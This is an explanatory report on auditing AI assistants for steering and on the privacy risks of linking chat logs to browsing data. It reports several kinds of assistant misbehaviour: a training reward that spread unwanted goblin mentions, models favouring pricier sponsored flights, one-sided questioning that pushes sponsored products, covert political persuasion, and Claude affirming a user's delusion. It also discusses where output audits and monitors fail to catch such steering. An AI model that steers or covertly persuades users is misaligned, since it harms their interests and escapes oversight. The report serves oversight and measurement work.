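The cause was a reward that OpenAI used in training to encourage the Nerdy personality. This reward tended to favor answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins in 76.2% of the datasets the company checked. These mentions spread to responses generated without the personality, probably partly because OpenAI reused the model's answers as training material.

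OpenAI retired the personality in mid-March 2026, about four months after the first check. But OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before finding the cause, and employees noticed the goblins as soon as they tested the model in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI then told the model not to mention creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Gizmodo's *'Never Talk About Goblins'* describes this instruction, which was in files that OpenAI had published. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quoted it on April 28, the day before OpenAI's explanation.

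According to OpenAI, people noticed the goblins by reading answers, not by looking at what users did afterward. The company publishes only relative increases, so outsiders can't calculate how many people saw one.

Iannelli and Ai used the episode to compare the audiences of two assistants. They found that ChatGPT users searched about 3.2 times as often as Gemini users for a creature the assistant had named, and visited fan or genre websites about 2.2 times as often. For brand searches, the ratio was only 1.3. They took this as further evidence that the two assistants have different users, but did not estimate how many searches the mentions caused. ChatGPT was naming creatures unusually often, so if mentions lead to searches, its users might have searched for creatures more even if the two audiences had been identical.

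### How to measure the goblins' effect

To estimate that influence, researchers with a joined panel could find people whose assistant mentioned goblins when answering an unrelated question, such as how to fix a spreadsheet. They would compare these people's searches for goblins over the next week with their goblin searches in earlier weeks, and with their searches for creatures the answer didn't name. A common cause of the question and the searches would be much less of a problem than with brand recommendations, since reading about goblins rarely leads people to ask about spreadsheets.

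The researchers could also compare ChatGPT users with Gemini users before and after the number of mentions changed. Iannelli and Ai place the episode in April 2026, when OpenAI explained it. A study that used that date would treat about five months of extra goblin mentions as the period before the change, and would then count searches by people who had read the news. The data should end by April 27, before the instruction attracted attention. Starting in November is also awkward because interest in goblins probably falls after Halloween, although Gemini users' searches would show how large that fall was.

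Mid-March is probably the best date, because users of the Nerdy personality lost it at a time they didn't choose. They may like fantasy more than other ChatGPT users, but the comparison would still be valid if the two groups had parallel trends.

The effect might be too small to detect. Suppose one answer in 1,000 mentioned a goblin before GPT-5.1 and the panel's members read 200,000 ChatGPT answers a week. A 175% rise would add 350 mentions a week. If 1% of those led to a search, the panel would record three or four extra searches a week, and searches about one popular fantasy game could easily obscure them. Finding no effect would also be weak evidence about whether recommendations influence people, because a passing metaphor gives them hardly any reason to look something up.

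### From errors to ordinary advice

Errors are a poor guide to how much of people's ordinary behavior assistants cause. Advertisements, shops and satisfied customers all send people to Garmin's website, whereas only the assistant sends them looking for a feature it invented. People who act on an error didn't check it first, and they may follow good advice more readily than others do. Deliberate steering by a provider would also usually leave no such trace, because it would send people to things that exist.

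Zhao and colleagues found that when an invented reference named a real scientist, that person had on average 68.8% more publications than the authors in comparable genuine references. The genuine references in the same papers also leaned toward prominent authors, which suggests that language models favor well-known names even when they suggest real works. But the people who cited invented references had published less than their peers, and newcomers may cite famous scientists even without a model's help because they know of fewer researchers.

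The known cases are also only those that somebody noticed. Holovaty monitors his error logs, and OpenCage asks new customers how they heard of it, but a shop may never record the phone calls it gets about a discount that an assistant invented. Fixing the problem can also erase the evidence. Once Soundslice could import tablature, those uploads no longer stood out as errors. Law advises website owners to redirect popular invented addresses to relevant real pages, after which those visits no longer appear among the site's missing-page errors.

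## What the data reveal about people, and how to protect them

Researchers would have to follow the same people from their conversations to their searches over several weeks to find out whether ChatGPT's mentions of goblins led anyone to search Google. Someone with access to such detailed records can identify the people in them, even after a company has removed the names.

### How records without names identify people

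In August 2006, AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users for researchers to study. AOL had replaced each username with a number, but the number stayed the same across all of a person's searches. As PPC Land recounts, one user had searched for numb fingers, single men, a local landscaper, a surname and a named housing development. Within days, reporters at the *New York Times* had identified her as a 62-year-old woman in a small town in Georgia.

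Each search reduced the number of people she could be, though no single one would have identified her. In a town of 12,000, if one resident in 500 has her surname, that leaves 24 people, and knowing her rough age as well might leave two or three.

Browsing records have the same weakness. In *Replication*, Mozilla researchers Bird, Segall and Lopatka (2020) studied two weeks of browsing by about 52,000 Firefox users. They treated the set of websites a person visited as a profile and found 48,919 distinct profiles, 99% of which belonged to only one person. Most people's profiles were still unique when the researchers included only 100 popular sites.

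A unique profile doesn't reveal a name by itself, but a company that knows who the person is and has its own record of their browsing, such as a shop or an advertising network, could match the two and identify them. Bird and colleagues therefore tested whether they could match people's profiles from two different weeks. They succeeded for about half of those who had visited at least 50 websites, and for more than 80% of those who had visited at least 150.

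Browsing histories get harder to match as people's habits change. *Identifying People by Their Browsing Histories* (2020) quotes the privacy researcher Lukasz Olejnik on his earlier study, in which up to 97% of histories were unique but only 38% of those he analyzed were stable over time. Olejnik still concludes that browsing histories are personal data, and the Mozilla results support this conclusion.

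### Why joined records reveal more

People often explain their circumstances to an assistant in a way they wouldn't in a search box. Suppose a woman asks an assistant how to leave a husband who controls her money. The conversation contains no names. Her browsing that day includes a hospital's staff login page and a primary school's lunch menu, neither of which reveals anything about her marriage. But someone who works at the same hospital and has both records might recognize her and learn about the marriage. The next week's browsing could also show whether she contacted a lawyer.

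Iannelli and Ai needed an identifier that linked each person's conversations to their browsing. Deleting it afterward might not separate the two datasets, because links and times can still match them. If ChatGPT gives someone a link to a rarely visited page at 9:04, and the page's only visitor from ChatGPT that morning arrives at 9:05, the conversation and the visit almost certainly belong to the same person. If the visitor then orders something, the shop has a name and address that can be linked to the conversation.

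### Misuse and exposure

The antivirus company Avast sold its users' browsing records through its subsidiary Jumpshot. In a 2024 complaint, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that Avast had collected the records through its antivirus software and browser extensions, kept them indefinitely, and sold them to more than 100 other companies without adequate notice or consent. Avast had told users that its software would protect their privacy by blocking tracking.

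Jumpshot sold an "All Clicks Feed", which listed every web address that particular people had clicked while browsing. According to The Record, the advertising company Omnicom agreed in 2017 to pay about $2 million a year for such a feed. The contract allowed Omnicom to combine the records with data brokers' information about individual users, so leaving out names protected people very little.

Avast had to pay $16.5 million. The FTC's proposed terms also banned it from selling browsing data from Avast-branded products for advertising, and required it to delete the data Jumpshot received and any algorithms Jumpshot derived from them. The payment equals about eight years of Omnicom's fees. Jumpshot had more than 100 buyers, so it may well have earned more from the data than Avast paid.

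Browser extensions can collect conversations too. In December 2025, the security company Koi reported that Urban VPN Proxy, a free extension with more than six million users on Chrome, had been copying conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other assistants since July. The extension intercepted messages as the browser sent and received them, even when the user had switched the VPN off. Koi found the same code in other extensions from the same publisher, for a total of more than eight million users. The publisher's privacy policy mentioned the collection, but few people would expect it from a product that promises privacy. A research panel needs much the same access to people's browsers, and differs mostly in what participants have understood and agreed to and in what happens to the data afterward.

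A court can order even a careful company to keep records and hand them over. The *New York Times* and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence of how it uses their articles. In May 2025, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to keep conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including those that users had deleted themselves. OpenAI's general duty to keep new conversations ended that September. OpenAI proposed searching a sample of 20 million conversations and handing over only the relevant ones, but in November the judge ordered it to give the publishers' side the whole sample, with identifying details removed. A district judge upheld that order in January 2026.

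The recipients have to keep these conversations confidential, so the danger is far smaller than when AOL published its logs online. But a measurement company with a joined panel could receive a similar order. Deleting records on a regular schedule would limit what the company could have to hand over, though it would also prevent researchers from rechecking old results.

### Consent and minimum group sizes

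The simplest protection is to record only people who have agreed to it after learning what the software collects, who will receive the data and for how long. Most of the panels described so far do this, at the cost of a selection effect. Suppose one person in ten would join a panel, and recommendations raise visits by 4 percentage points among those people but by only 2 points among everyone else. The panel will show a lift of 4 points, when the average for the whole population is

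$$0.1\times4+0.9\times2=2.2.$$

Consent also covers only the person who gives it. Someone who asks an assistant about a friend's drinking has not obtained the friend's permission.

Companies can also withhold any figure that describes too few people. Iannelli and Ai require a minimum number of different users, brands and rows of data behind each result. This prevents the most obvious disclosures, such as a table showing that the only panel member in a village visited a clinic.

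Someone can get around a minimum group size by comparing two publications. For example, a company might report that 41 of 1,000 panel members in a town searched for help with debt. If its corrected report leaves out one person and gives 40 of 999, anyone who knows who was removed can tell that this person searched for help with debt. Minimum sizes can also hide the people whom an investigator would most like to protect. If the minimum is 50 and only 30 members have a particular illness, the company can't publish anything about what assistants advise that group to buy.

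### Keeping raw records on the user's device

A measurement company doesn't always need people's full histories. Software on a person's laptop could check whether an assistant recommended Garmin and whether the person visited Garmin's site within seven days, then send the company only those two answers. The conversation and browsing history would stay on the laptop.

The drawback is that researchers have to know exactly what to ask beforehand, and they often learn from raw records that their first question was wrong. Shi and colleagues, for example, might never have noticed that most apparent referrals from ChatGPT were background requests if devices had sent them only a count of referrals.

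*Secure aggregation* lets a company learn a total without seeing any individual's answer. Suppose Ana and Carl visited Garmin's site and Ben did not, so Ana's and Carl's answers are 1 and Ben's is 0. Each pair of devices agrees on a secret random number. One device adds it to its answer, and the other subtracts it.

| Device | Answer | Secret numbers | Number it sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's | 1 | +40 (with Ben), +25 (with Carl) | 66 |
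| Ben's | 0 | −40 (with Ana), +60 (with Carl) | 20 |
| Carl's | 1 | −25 (with Ana), −60 (with Ben) | −84 |
| Total | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The company receives 66, 20 and −84, and can't learn anything useful from any one of them. When it adds the three, the secret numbers cancel, leaving the correct total of 2. Real systems use much larger numbers and can finish the sum even if a device disconnects.

Because the company sees only the sum, it has trouble spotting a faulty device or a person who sends false answers. It also can't split the total by age later unless the devices reported each age group separately. An exact total can still reveal what individuals did. If only three people reported and the total is 3, the company knows that all of them visited the site.

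### Differential privacy

*Differential privacy* is a mathematical guarantee that a published statistic barely depends on any one person's data. A company achieves it by adding random noise to the statistic. If $M$ is the procedure that calculates the statistic and adds the noise, it satisfies the guarantee when

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]$$

for every two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ only in one person's records, and for every set $S$ of possible results. The number $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and smaller values protect people more. With $\varepsilon=1$, taking part can make any published result at most $e\approx2.7$ times as likely as it would have been without you. This holds whatever else an attacker knows, so the attack with the corrected report no longer works reliably.

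The standard way to protect a count is the *Laplace mechanism*, which adds a random number $x$ drawn from the distribution

$$p(x)=\frac{1}{2b}\,e^{-|x|/b},\qquad b=\frac{\text{sensitivity}}{\varepsilon}.$$

The *sensitivity* is the largest total change that one person can make across all the published numbers. Removing a person shifts the true answer by at most that amount, which changes the height of the curve by a factor of at most $e^{\text{sensitivity}/b}=e^{\varepsilon}$, as the guarantee requires.

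The noise has a standard deviation of $\sqrt2\,b$. If a company publishes how many people visited Garmin's site, counting each person at most once, the sensitivity is 1, so with $\varepsilon=1$ the standard deviation is about 1.4 people. If the company publishes counts for 50 brands and one person could appear in all of them, the sensitivity is 50, and each count needs noise with a standard deviation of about 71 people.

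The company could count each person for at most five brands, which would reduce the standard deviation of the noise to about 7. It would then lose some visits by people who looked at many brands, and these may be the most active shoppers. Repeated publication also weakens the protection. To publish a single count every week for a year with a total $\varepsilon$ of 1, the company would need noise with a standard deviation of about 74 each week.

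It also matters who adds the noise. If the company does, people have to trust it with the true count. If each person's device adds Laplace noise to its own answer, nobody has to trust the company, but the noise accumulates. The total from 100,000 devices would have a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{100{,}000}\times1.4\approx450$ instead of 1.4. Secure aggregation is a compromise, because each device can add a small share of the noise and the company sees only the noisy total.

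### What the noise hides

Here are two invented comparisons between people who received a recommendation and a group of the same size who did not. One involves a watch brand and uses the rates of 5.5% and 3.1% that Iannelli and Ai found for visits to brands' own sites. The other involves a fraudulent debt adviser.

| | Watch brand | Debt adviser |
|---|---|---|
| People in each group | 100,000 | 200 |
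| Visits with a recommendation | 5,500 | 12 |
| Visits without one | 3,100 | 2 |
| Extra visits | 2,400 | 10 |
| Noise in the difference, one brand per person | 2 | 2 |
| Noise in the difference, 50 brands per person | 100 | 100 |

The noise rows give standard deviations with $\varepsilon=1$. The noise is the same in both cases because it depends on how much one person can contribute, not on how many people take part. The watch brand's 2,400 extra visits stand out clearly even when each person can appear in 50 counts. The debt adviser's 10 extra visits would stand out from noise of 2 but be invisible in noise of 100, although the adviser gained twice as many visitors per person as the watch brand.

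If the effect is 5 percentage points and the noise is 100 visits, a group would need about 4,000 people for the extra visits to be twice the noise. If the noise is 2 visits, 80 people would be enough, though ordinary sampling error would then matter more. Statistics precise enough for a large advertiser may therefore be useless for finding out whether an assistant sends people with a rare illness to a fake clinic.

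Someone worried about debt advice could publish that one count alone, with little noise, instead of dividing the same privacy budget among counts for 50 brands. Differential privacy is a much greater obstacle to finding harms that nobody has thought to measure, because analysts usually find those by looking through detailed records. A company that sells measurement to brands also has more reason to publish counts for those brands than for small groups of vulnerable people.

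### The EU's order on Google's search data

The largest current test of these protections comes from the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law that requires Google to give rival search engines anonymized data on what people search for, see and click. On July 16, 2026, the European Commission specified how Google must do this, and its guide, *Alphabet specification proceedings*, explains the reasons. AI chatbots that search the web can also qualify for the data.

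Google had offered its own dataset since March 2024. It included a search only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months. This threshold protected people well, but it removed nearly all rare searches, which smaller search engines need most. Only one company licensed the data, according to PPC Land's account of the full decision, which is also the source of the figures below.

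| | Google's earlier dataset | The Commission's method |
|---|---|---|
| What must be common | The whole search | Each word or name in it |
| Minimum number of users | 30 | More than 50 |
| Unique searches removed | 90–100% | 10–20% |
| Most precise location | Country | Region of roughly 150,000–800,000 people |
| Form of the data | Quarterly totals | Daily batches of individual searches, at least a week old |

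Under the new method, Google first removes usernames, IP addresses and exact times, so that recipients can't easily tell which searches came from the same person. This addresses AOL's mistake. Google then deletes searches that contain a rare word or name, as well as the longest 5% in each language. It must also place every remaining search in a group of at least 1,000 users with the same location, language and type of device. If a region has too few users, Google gives only the country, and if the country also has too few, it deletes the search.

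Google can link up to three searches by the same person when, for example, the person adds words to the previous search or clicks a suggested correction. The linked searches show how people refine a search but usually reveal little more about them than the final search does.

Contracts also require recipients to keep the data separate from their other records, delete it within 13 months and never try to identify anyone. Independent auditors check each recipient's safeguards before it gets access and at least once a year afterward.

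Damien Desfontaines, a privacy specialist whom the Commission paid to help design the method, explains it in *How and why Google will share anonymized search data with their competitors* (2026). He writes that formal guarantees like differential privacy would be largely incompatible with making the data useful. That is because differential privacy has to conceal any search whose appearance in the data would depend entirely on one person, and PPC Land reports that 80–90% of distinct searches over 13 months were each made by only one user.

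The protections also make the data poorly suited to measuring an assistant's influence. Recipients could see how many searches for "Garmin" came from a region on a given day, but not whether the searchers had just asked ChatGPT about watches. The contracts also forbid recipients to link the data to other records or to use the data for anything except improving a search service.

### Objections from both sides

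In *Search Data, Privacy, and the Limits of Heuristics*, Lison, Sánchez and Stalla-Bourdillon argue that the Commission's April draft removed too much data and still protected people too little. They mainly object that the method checks each part of a search separately. "Ghent choir conductor knee surgery" contains only common words, but perhaps only one person has ever typed them together. The final decision raised the minimum group size from 50 users to 1,000 and made the regions larger. However, the objection still applies because the users in a group only have to share a location, language and device type, and don't have to have made the same search.

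Wolters Kluwer's *Unique Does not Mean Identifiable*, a post on the publisher's legal blog, gives the opposing view. A search for "best climbing gym Vienna 2026" may be unique because people phrase things differently, and it doesn't reveal who made it. Even the search about the conductor could have come from the conductor, a relative or a member of the choir. The law requires Google to conceal who made a search, but not everyone whom people search for. The data could therefore still expose the conductor, although ordinary data protection law applies to such information.

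Lison and colleagues would prefer *k-anonymity* for the whole record, which requires at least $k$ people to share the same search, location and other details. An attacker who picked one of them at random would be right at most $1/k$ of the time, or about 9% with $k=11$. The European Medicines Agency accepts that level of risk for medical data. Google could make rare searches more general until enough of them matched, instead of deleting them.

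This would give a clearer guarantee, but Google would have to alter nearly all distinct searches, because most are made by only one person. Google proposed something similar in May 2026, replacing rare searches with the closest common ones. In one example, "bus from dundrum to red cow" became "dundrum to red cow", which no longer shows that the person wanted a bus. The Commission calculated that fewer than 10% of unique searches would have kept their original wording over 13 months.

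Google's strongest evidence against the Commission's method was its own test of the April draft. Google said its engineers identified several people in under two hours. The Commission replied that Google had picked out unusually revealing searches and ignored the contracts and audits. The Commission also said the examples didn't show that an attacker could find a chosen person or identify people in large numbers. Desfontaines accepts that a small number of searches may remain identifiable, and says the Commission strengthened the method where Google's tests had exposed serious problems.

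The Commission's own experts tested whether a language model could work out which searches came from the same person. For searches on similar topics in a group of 1,000, it was right as little as 10% of the time, and for unrelated searches it did little better than guessing. The result for unrelated searches is more reassuring, because linking unrelated searches is what exposed the woman in AOL's data. However, the experts' report wrongly gave a success rate of 20% for very similar searches in a group of 5,000, when the correct figure was about 50%. The Commission called this a clerical mistake that didn't affect the findings.

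Google has an interest in keeping its data from competitors, and it confirmed to the Commission that it had paid several people who responded to the public consultation. But Brave, which runs a rival search engine, also objected to the draft. TechRadar quotes a Brave representative as saying there should be "no sharing of the Search dataset in its current form". Brave offers its search results to other companies, so it too might lose business if they could get better data from Google.

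On September 29, 2026, Google challenged the order at the EU's General Court and asked the court to suspend it in the meantime, as The News International (2026) reports in *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals*. Google complained that it would have to share private search histories "without sufficient anonymization" (Schwartz, *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*, 2026). According to the Commission's guide, Google won't share anyone's search history, only separate searches and the short linked sequences. Unless the court intervenes, competitors could start receiving the data in early 2027.

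## Whether these signals could reveal an assistant that steers people

Suppose an assistant that recommends Garmin in 30% of its answers about running watches starts recommending it in 40%, and the provider doesn't announce the change. An auditor who regularly asks the assistant about watches could detect this by counting the answers that recommend Garmin. Garmin would get slightly more visitors, most of whom would appear in its records as coming from Google. A company with a clickstream panel would see slightly more of its members open Garmin's site. The auditor would be much more likely to notice the change than either company, because only a small part of the change in the answers carries over into visits.

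### How many people a monitor would need

Assume that 3.1% of people who ask about running watches visit Garmin's site within a week if the assistant doesn't recommend it, and that a recommendation adds 2.4 points, as Iannelli and Ai estimated from their joined panel. The share of people who visit is then

$$\text{before: }0.031+0.30\times0.024=0.0382,\qquad\text{after: }0.031+0.40\times0.024=0.0406.$$

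Recommendations rise by 10 percentage points, but visits rise by only 0.24. To tell two shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ apart, a monitor needs about

$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

people in each period, where 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. For visits, this is

$$\frac{7.84\times(0.0367+0.0390)}{0.0024^2}\approx103{,}000.$$

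For an auditor who counts recommendations, it is

$$\frac{7.84\times(0.21+0.24)}{0.10^2}\approx353.$$

The 103,000 people would include about 250 extra visitors, while chance alone would typically shift the difference by about 90. Larger shifts are much easier to detect, but the audit still has an advantage.

| Recommendations rise from 30% to | Visits rise by | People needed in each period | Audited answers needed in each period |
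|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 0.12 points | 406,000 | 1,370 |
| 40% | 0.24 points | 103,000 | 353 |
| 60% | 0.72 points | 12,100 | 40 |

No panel described so far has close to 103,000 people who have all asked about the same kind of product. According to a study cited in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, users asked for product or service recommendations in about 2% of ChatGPT conversations in 2025. At that rate, the 263,008 conversations in Shi and colleagues' panel would include about 5,300 such requests over ten months. Even if all of them were about running watches, that would be about a twentieth of what the monitor needs for one period.

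A company with a joined panel can also read the assistant's answers, so it would need only about 350 relevant conversations in each period to see that the recommendations had changed. The 103,000 figure is for detecting the change in people's behavior.

The audit is also cheap. In *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) paid $163 to ask a model with web search 2,065 questions. At that price, 706 questions would be enough for both periods and cost about $56.

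These calculations simplify a good deal, and most of the simplifications make the change in visits look easier to detect than it is:

- They treat the 2.4 points as entirely caused by recommendations. If half of it came from interests that people already had, visits would rise by only 0.12 points, and the monitor would need about 400,000 people in each period.
- They assume that the new recommendations work as well as the old ones. Some may go to people whom a Garmin suits less well.
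- They assume that nothing else changes. If the second period includes the weeks before Christmas, a larger sample will only measure the Christmas effect more precisely, so the monitor would need a comparison group.

The audit's 353 is too low as well, because it treats every answer as independent. The researchers behind *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* asked 117 questions three times each, which gives 351 answers per assistant. If answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.5, those 351 would carry as much information as

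$$\frac{351}{1+(3-1)\times0.5}\approx176$$

independent ones. An auditor therefore does better to ask many different questions than to repeat a few.

Repeating questions still helps measure how much an assistant's answers vary on their own. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026) reports that three assistants named their favorite brand or other option in 70–76% of responses, averaged over many topics, and that these preferences were stable across runs. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* found that recommended products often changed when the researchers repeated a question. An assistant may name the same watch brand each time but a different model, so an auditor will probably get a steadier baseline by counting brands rather than products.

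### False alarms

A monitor who tests 1,000 brands every week at the 5% level will get about 50 false alarms a week even if the assistant never changes. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. This replaces 1.96 in the formula with 4.06 and roughly triples the sample needed, to about 315,000 people or 1,080 audited answers in each period. Each week would still have up to a 5% chance of at least one false alarm, so the monitor should expect two or three such weeks a year.

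Choosing a hypothesis in advance avoids most of this problem. Suppose 100 of the brands advertise with the provider, and the monitor has data on about 1,030 relevant people for each advertiser in each period. If recommendations of every advertiser rise from 30% to 40%, a test of any single advertiser has about a 6% chance of raising an alarm, hardly more than if nothing had changed. But if the monitor decides beforehand to test only whether advertisers gain on average, that one test uses all 103,000 observations and has an 80% chance of detecting the change.

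A monitor who searches the data before choosing a hypothesis can nearly always find some group that gained, such as brands with short names or brands from Finland. Publishing the hypothesis, the list of advertisers and the dates before collecting the data would let others check that the monitor didn't choose them to fit the results.

Advertisers might also gain visits for reasons unrelated to the answers. A company that starts advertising in ChatGPT may start a television campaign in the same week, and people may click the advertisement itself. Comparing advertisers with similar companies that don't advertise would remove changes that affect both groups, such as Christmas, but it would require about twice as many people in each group and wouldn't remove the effect of the television campaign. An audit avoids that effect because it counts what the assistant recommends, regardless of what people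 have seen on television. A rise in advertisers' visits is therefore best treated as a reason to look closely at the answers.

OpenAI extended advertisements in ChatGPT to 31 European markets in August 2026, according to *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*. An auditor who had saved ChatGPT's answers from those markets before then could check whether it began to recommend the new advertisers more often, using countries without advertisements for comparison.

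### Which kinds of steering leave traces

| Steering toward | In an output audit | In downstream telemetry |
|---|---|---|
| An advertiser or the provider's own products | Visible if the questions are realistic | Visible if many people ask |
| A news site | Visible in the sources cited | Visible in clicks |
| A candidate | Visible in the answers | Mostly invisible, because votes are secret |
| A belief | Visible if the subject comes up | Usually invisible |
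| Harm to a few people in crisis | Visible only in long, realistic conversations | Too rare for most panels |

Steering toward advertisers is the easiest kind to detect because an auditor can list the advertisers beforehand. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated an earlier experiment in which a model is the booking assistant for a travel site with sponsoring airlines. A user wants to fly to Mumbai, and the model can recommend a sponsored flight that costs $1,200–1,500 or a comparable one that costs $500–700. Ten open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, and two OpenAI models did so 53.0% of the time. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rates fell to 1.0% and 0%, respectively. Asking for a table could help travelers, but an auditor who asks unusually careful questions could miss steering that most people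 would encounter.

Counting the recommendations can also produce large errors. Maier and colleagues used a language model to label the answers and at first limited its replies to 64 tokens, or roughly 50 words. One labeling model used all 64 on its reasoning and returned no label, so the rate of sponsored recommendations appeared to be 4.7%, when the original study implied about 65%. Two other small mistakes also shifted results by tens of percentage points. An error that stays the same in both periods may partly cancel out, but an auditor who changed the labeling method between periods could easily create or hide a ten-point shift.

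An assistant can also favor an advertiser through the questions it asks the user. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) gives an example with two pairs of headphones that have equal battery life. One pair is more comfortable, and the other is better on a third feature. The assistant asks only whether comfort or battery life matters more. Two imaginary shoppers both answer "comfort" and get the comfortable pair, but one of them cares most about the feature the assistant never mentioned and would have been better off with the other pair. The two conversations are identical, so nobody can tell from the text which shopper got good advice.

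Li then tested this with simulated shoppers. When Li told a model to ask about the sponsored product's strength and leave out its rival's, a second model, which had no information about the sponsorship, chose the sponsored product in 70% of 40 cases, up from 40%. Telling the first model only that the platform would benefit from a sale had no effect on the choices. A third model reviewed 20 of the conversations with one-sided questions and judged every recommendation consistent with what the shopper had said, but it also found that the questions left out an important trade-off. Auditors should therefore check an assistant's questions as well as its final answers. The test involved no real people, so it doesn't show how often one-sided questions would sway them.

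#### News and politics

Assistants name their news sources more openly than their reasons for recommending a watch, so an auditor could test whether commercial agreements affect which sources they cite. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* notes that OpenAI's partnership with the publisher Axel Springer makes articles from *Politico* and *Business Insider* available in ChatGPT. The auditor could check whether ChatGPT cites those two more often than similar publications without an agreement, and use clickstream panels to measure how many readers the two gained. A difference in citations wouldn't prove favoritism, because ChatGPT may be unable to read the other publications.

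Advice about candidates is much rarer. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* reports that about half a percent of US conversations with Claude were about politics, and only 3% of those ended in advice or a recommendation. In late September 2026, about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude included a request for a voting recommendation, according to Anthropic figures cited in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). At that rate, a panel with 263,008 conversations would contain about 26 such requests, whereas an auditor can make as many as necessary.

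*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which conversations with a persuasive chatbot raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. The researchers found no sign that the conversations that changed attitudes most also changed behavior most, so opinion surveys are a poor substitute for records of what people do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI was better than professional canvassers at persuading people to give real money to charity.

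In these experiments, the researchers gave the models the task of persuading people. No published study appears to have linked a public assistant's ordinary answers to people's later votes, donations or petition signatures. The joined-panel studies by Scrunch AI and Similarweb cover consumer products, travel and finance, but not politics or medical decisions.

#### Beliefs that lead to no click

Velez and colleagues built their own assistant and recruited 3,160 registered voters to use it. After four weeks, they gave some participants a version that argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It was supposed to raise the subject only when it fitted naturally, and it did so in about 3.4% of conversations. Over eight weeks, this moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. A single openly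 persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations.

Usage records would not have revealed the hidden instruction, because participants with the altered assistant sent about as many messages as everyone else. But in the final survey, they were slightly more likely to call the assistant biased and less willing to keep using it. A monitor might therefore learn more by asking users about their experience than by counting their visits.

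Velez and colleagues argue that outsiders could detect covert persuasion because it has to appear in the assistant's answers. They are right in principle, and people noticed ChatGPT's goblins this way. But their own assistant would have been harder to catch than they suggest, because it argued against whatever each person believed. An auditor who combined answers from many accounts would have found arguments on both sides and perhaps no overall slant. To find the pattern, the auditor would need to compare the answers given to accounts that had expressed support for a basic income with those given to accounts that had opposed it.

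### What output audits miss

An assistant can use what it remembers about a person, but most auditors' accounts have no earlier conversations for it to draw on. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* put each question to ChatGPT and Gemini in a fresh browser without logging in. This made the results easier to compare, but it would miss an assistant that recommended advertisers mainly to people whose earlier conversations suggested they were about to buy. Auditors can create histories for invented users, though they have to guess which details matter. A joined panel instead records the answers that real people get.

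Real questions are also hard to imitate. The researchers took theirs from two public collections of conversations that over-represent people interested in technology. They left out questions that were very specific or mentioned a place, and the median remaining question was eight words long. Someone who has spent twenty minutes telling an assistant about a knee injury may get a different recommendation from someone who types "best running watch".

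Many auditors send questions through an API, the connection that providers offer to software developers, instead of using the public product, because it is faster and lets them choose the model. When the researchers sent the same question to ChatGPT's public product and its API less than a third of a second apart, the two answers shared an average of only 12.0% of their source websites. The figure for Gemini was 14.8%. Some of this difference is ordinary variation between answers, but a monitor who wants to know what consumers see should use the version that consumers use.

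Audits also can't show whether a change in the answers affects what people choose. In the ebook experiment by Salvi and colleagues, an auditor could have seen how differently the neutral and persuasive chatbots described sponsored books, but only people's choices showed how much the wording mattered.

### Providers' studies of their own logs

Providers have far more conversations than any panel, so they can study rare problems. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used models to check 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for the potential to distort a person's beliefs, take over their moral judgments or make important decisions for them. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. The most common severe problem was the potential to distort beliefs, which occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. One example is Claude confirming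 someone's delusion that the government was following them.

By the same formula, a monitor would need about 31,000 conversations in each period to detect a doubling of that rate. That is more than a month of conversations in Shi and colleagues' panel, but a tiny sample for a provider. Such cases would be hard to find with an output audit, because the delusions often developed over dozens of messages as the user looked for confirmation and Claude supplied it.

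Logs are much weaker evidence of what people did afterward. Sharma and colleagues studied each conversation separately, so they could tell that someone had acted only if the person mentioned it there. They found signs that people had adopted or acted on distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations. In another 0.018%, people had typically sent a message that Claude wrote and then regretted it. Both figures are probably too low, since someone who ends a relationship on Claude's advice may never go back to say so.

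Browsing records would show only some of these consequences. A panel might record that a person canceled a subscription or looked for a lawyer, but not that they sent a hurtful text. The most serious effects of assistants could therefore be missing from both logs and telemetry.

Providers also choose which questions to study and which results to publish. Anthropic (2026) tried to reduce this problem by letting three outside research groups design their own studies of about 250,000 conversations each. The groups could publish unfavorable results, and Anthropic could object only on grounds such as privacy, accuracy and confidentiality. The researchers wrote questions for Claude to answer about every conversation and received only the resulting categories and percentages.

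Outsiders could use this arrangement to look for steering. If users asked for recommendations in 2% of the conversations, as in ChatGPT, each sample would contain about 5,000 such conversations. That would be enough to detect a ten-point shift toward a group of companies named in advance, though probably not a shift toward one watchmaker.

The arrangement has three weaknesses for this purpose. Researchers couldn't read the conversations, so they had trouble noticing when a badly worded question produced misleading categories. Anthropic drops any category with too few conversations or accounts, which protects privacy but, like privacy noise, can hide rare harms. Each dataset also needed a privacy review, and Anthropic found the pilot slow and expensive to run, so weekly monitoring would require a simpler process.

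### Good advice and undue steering

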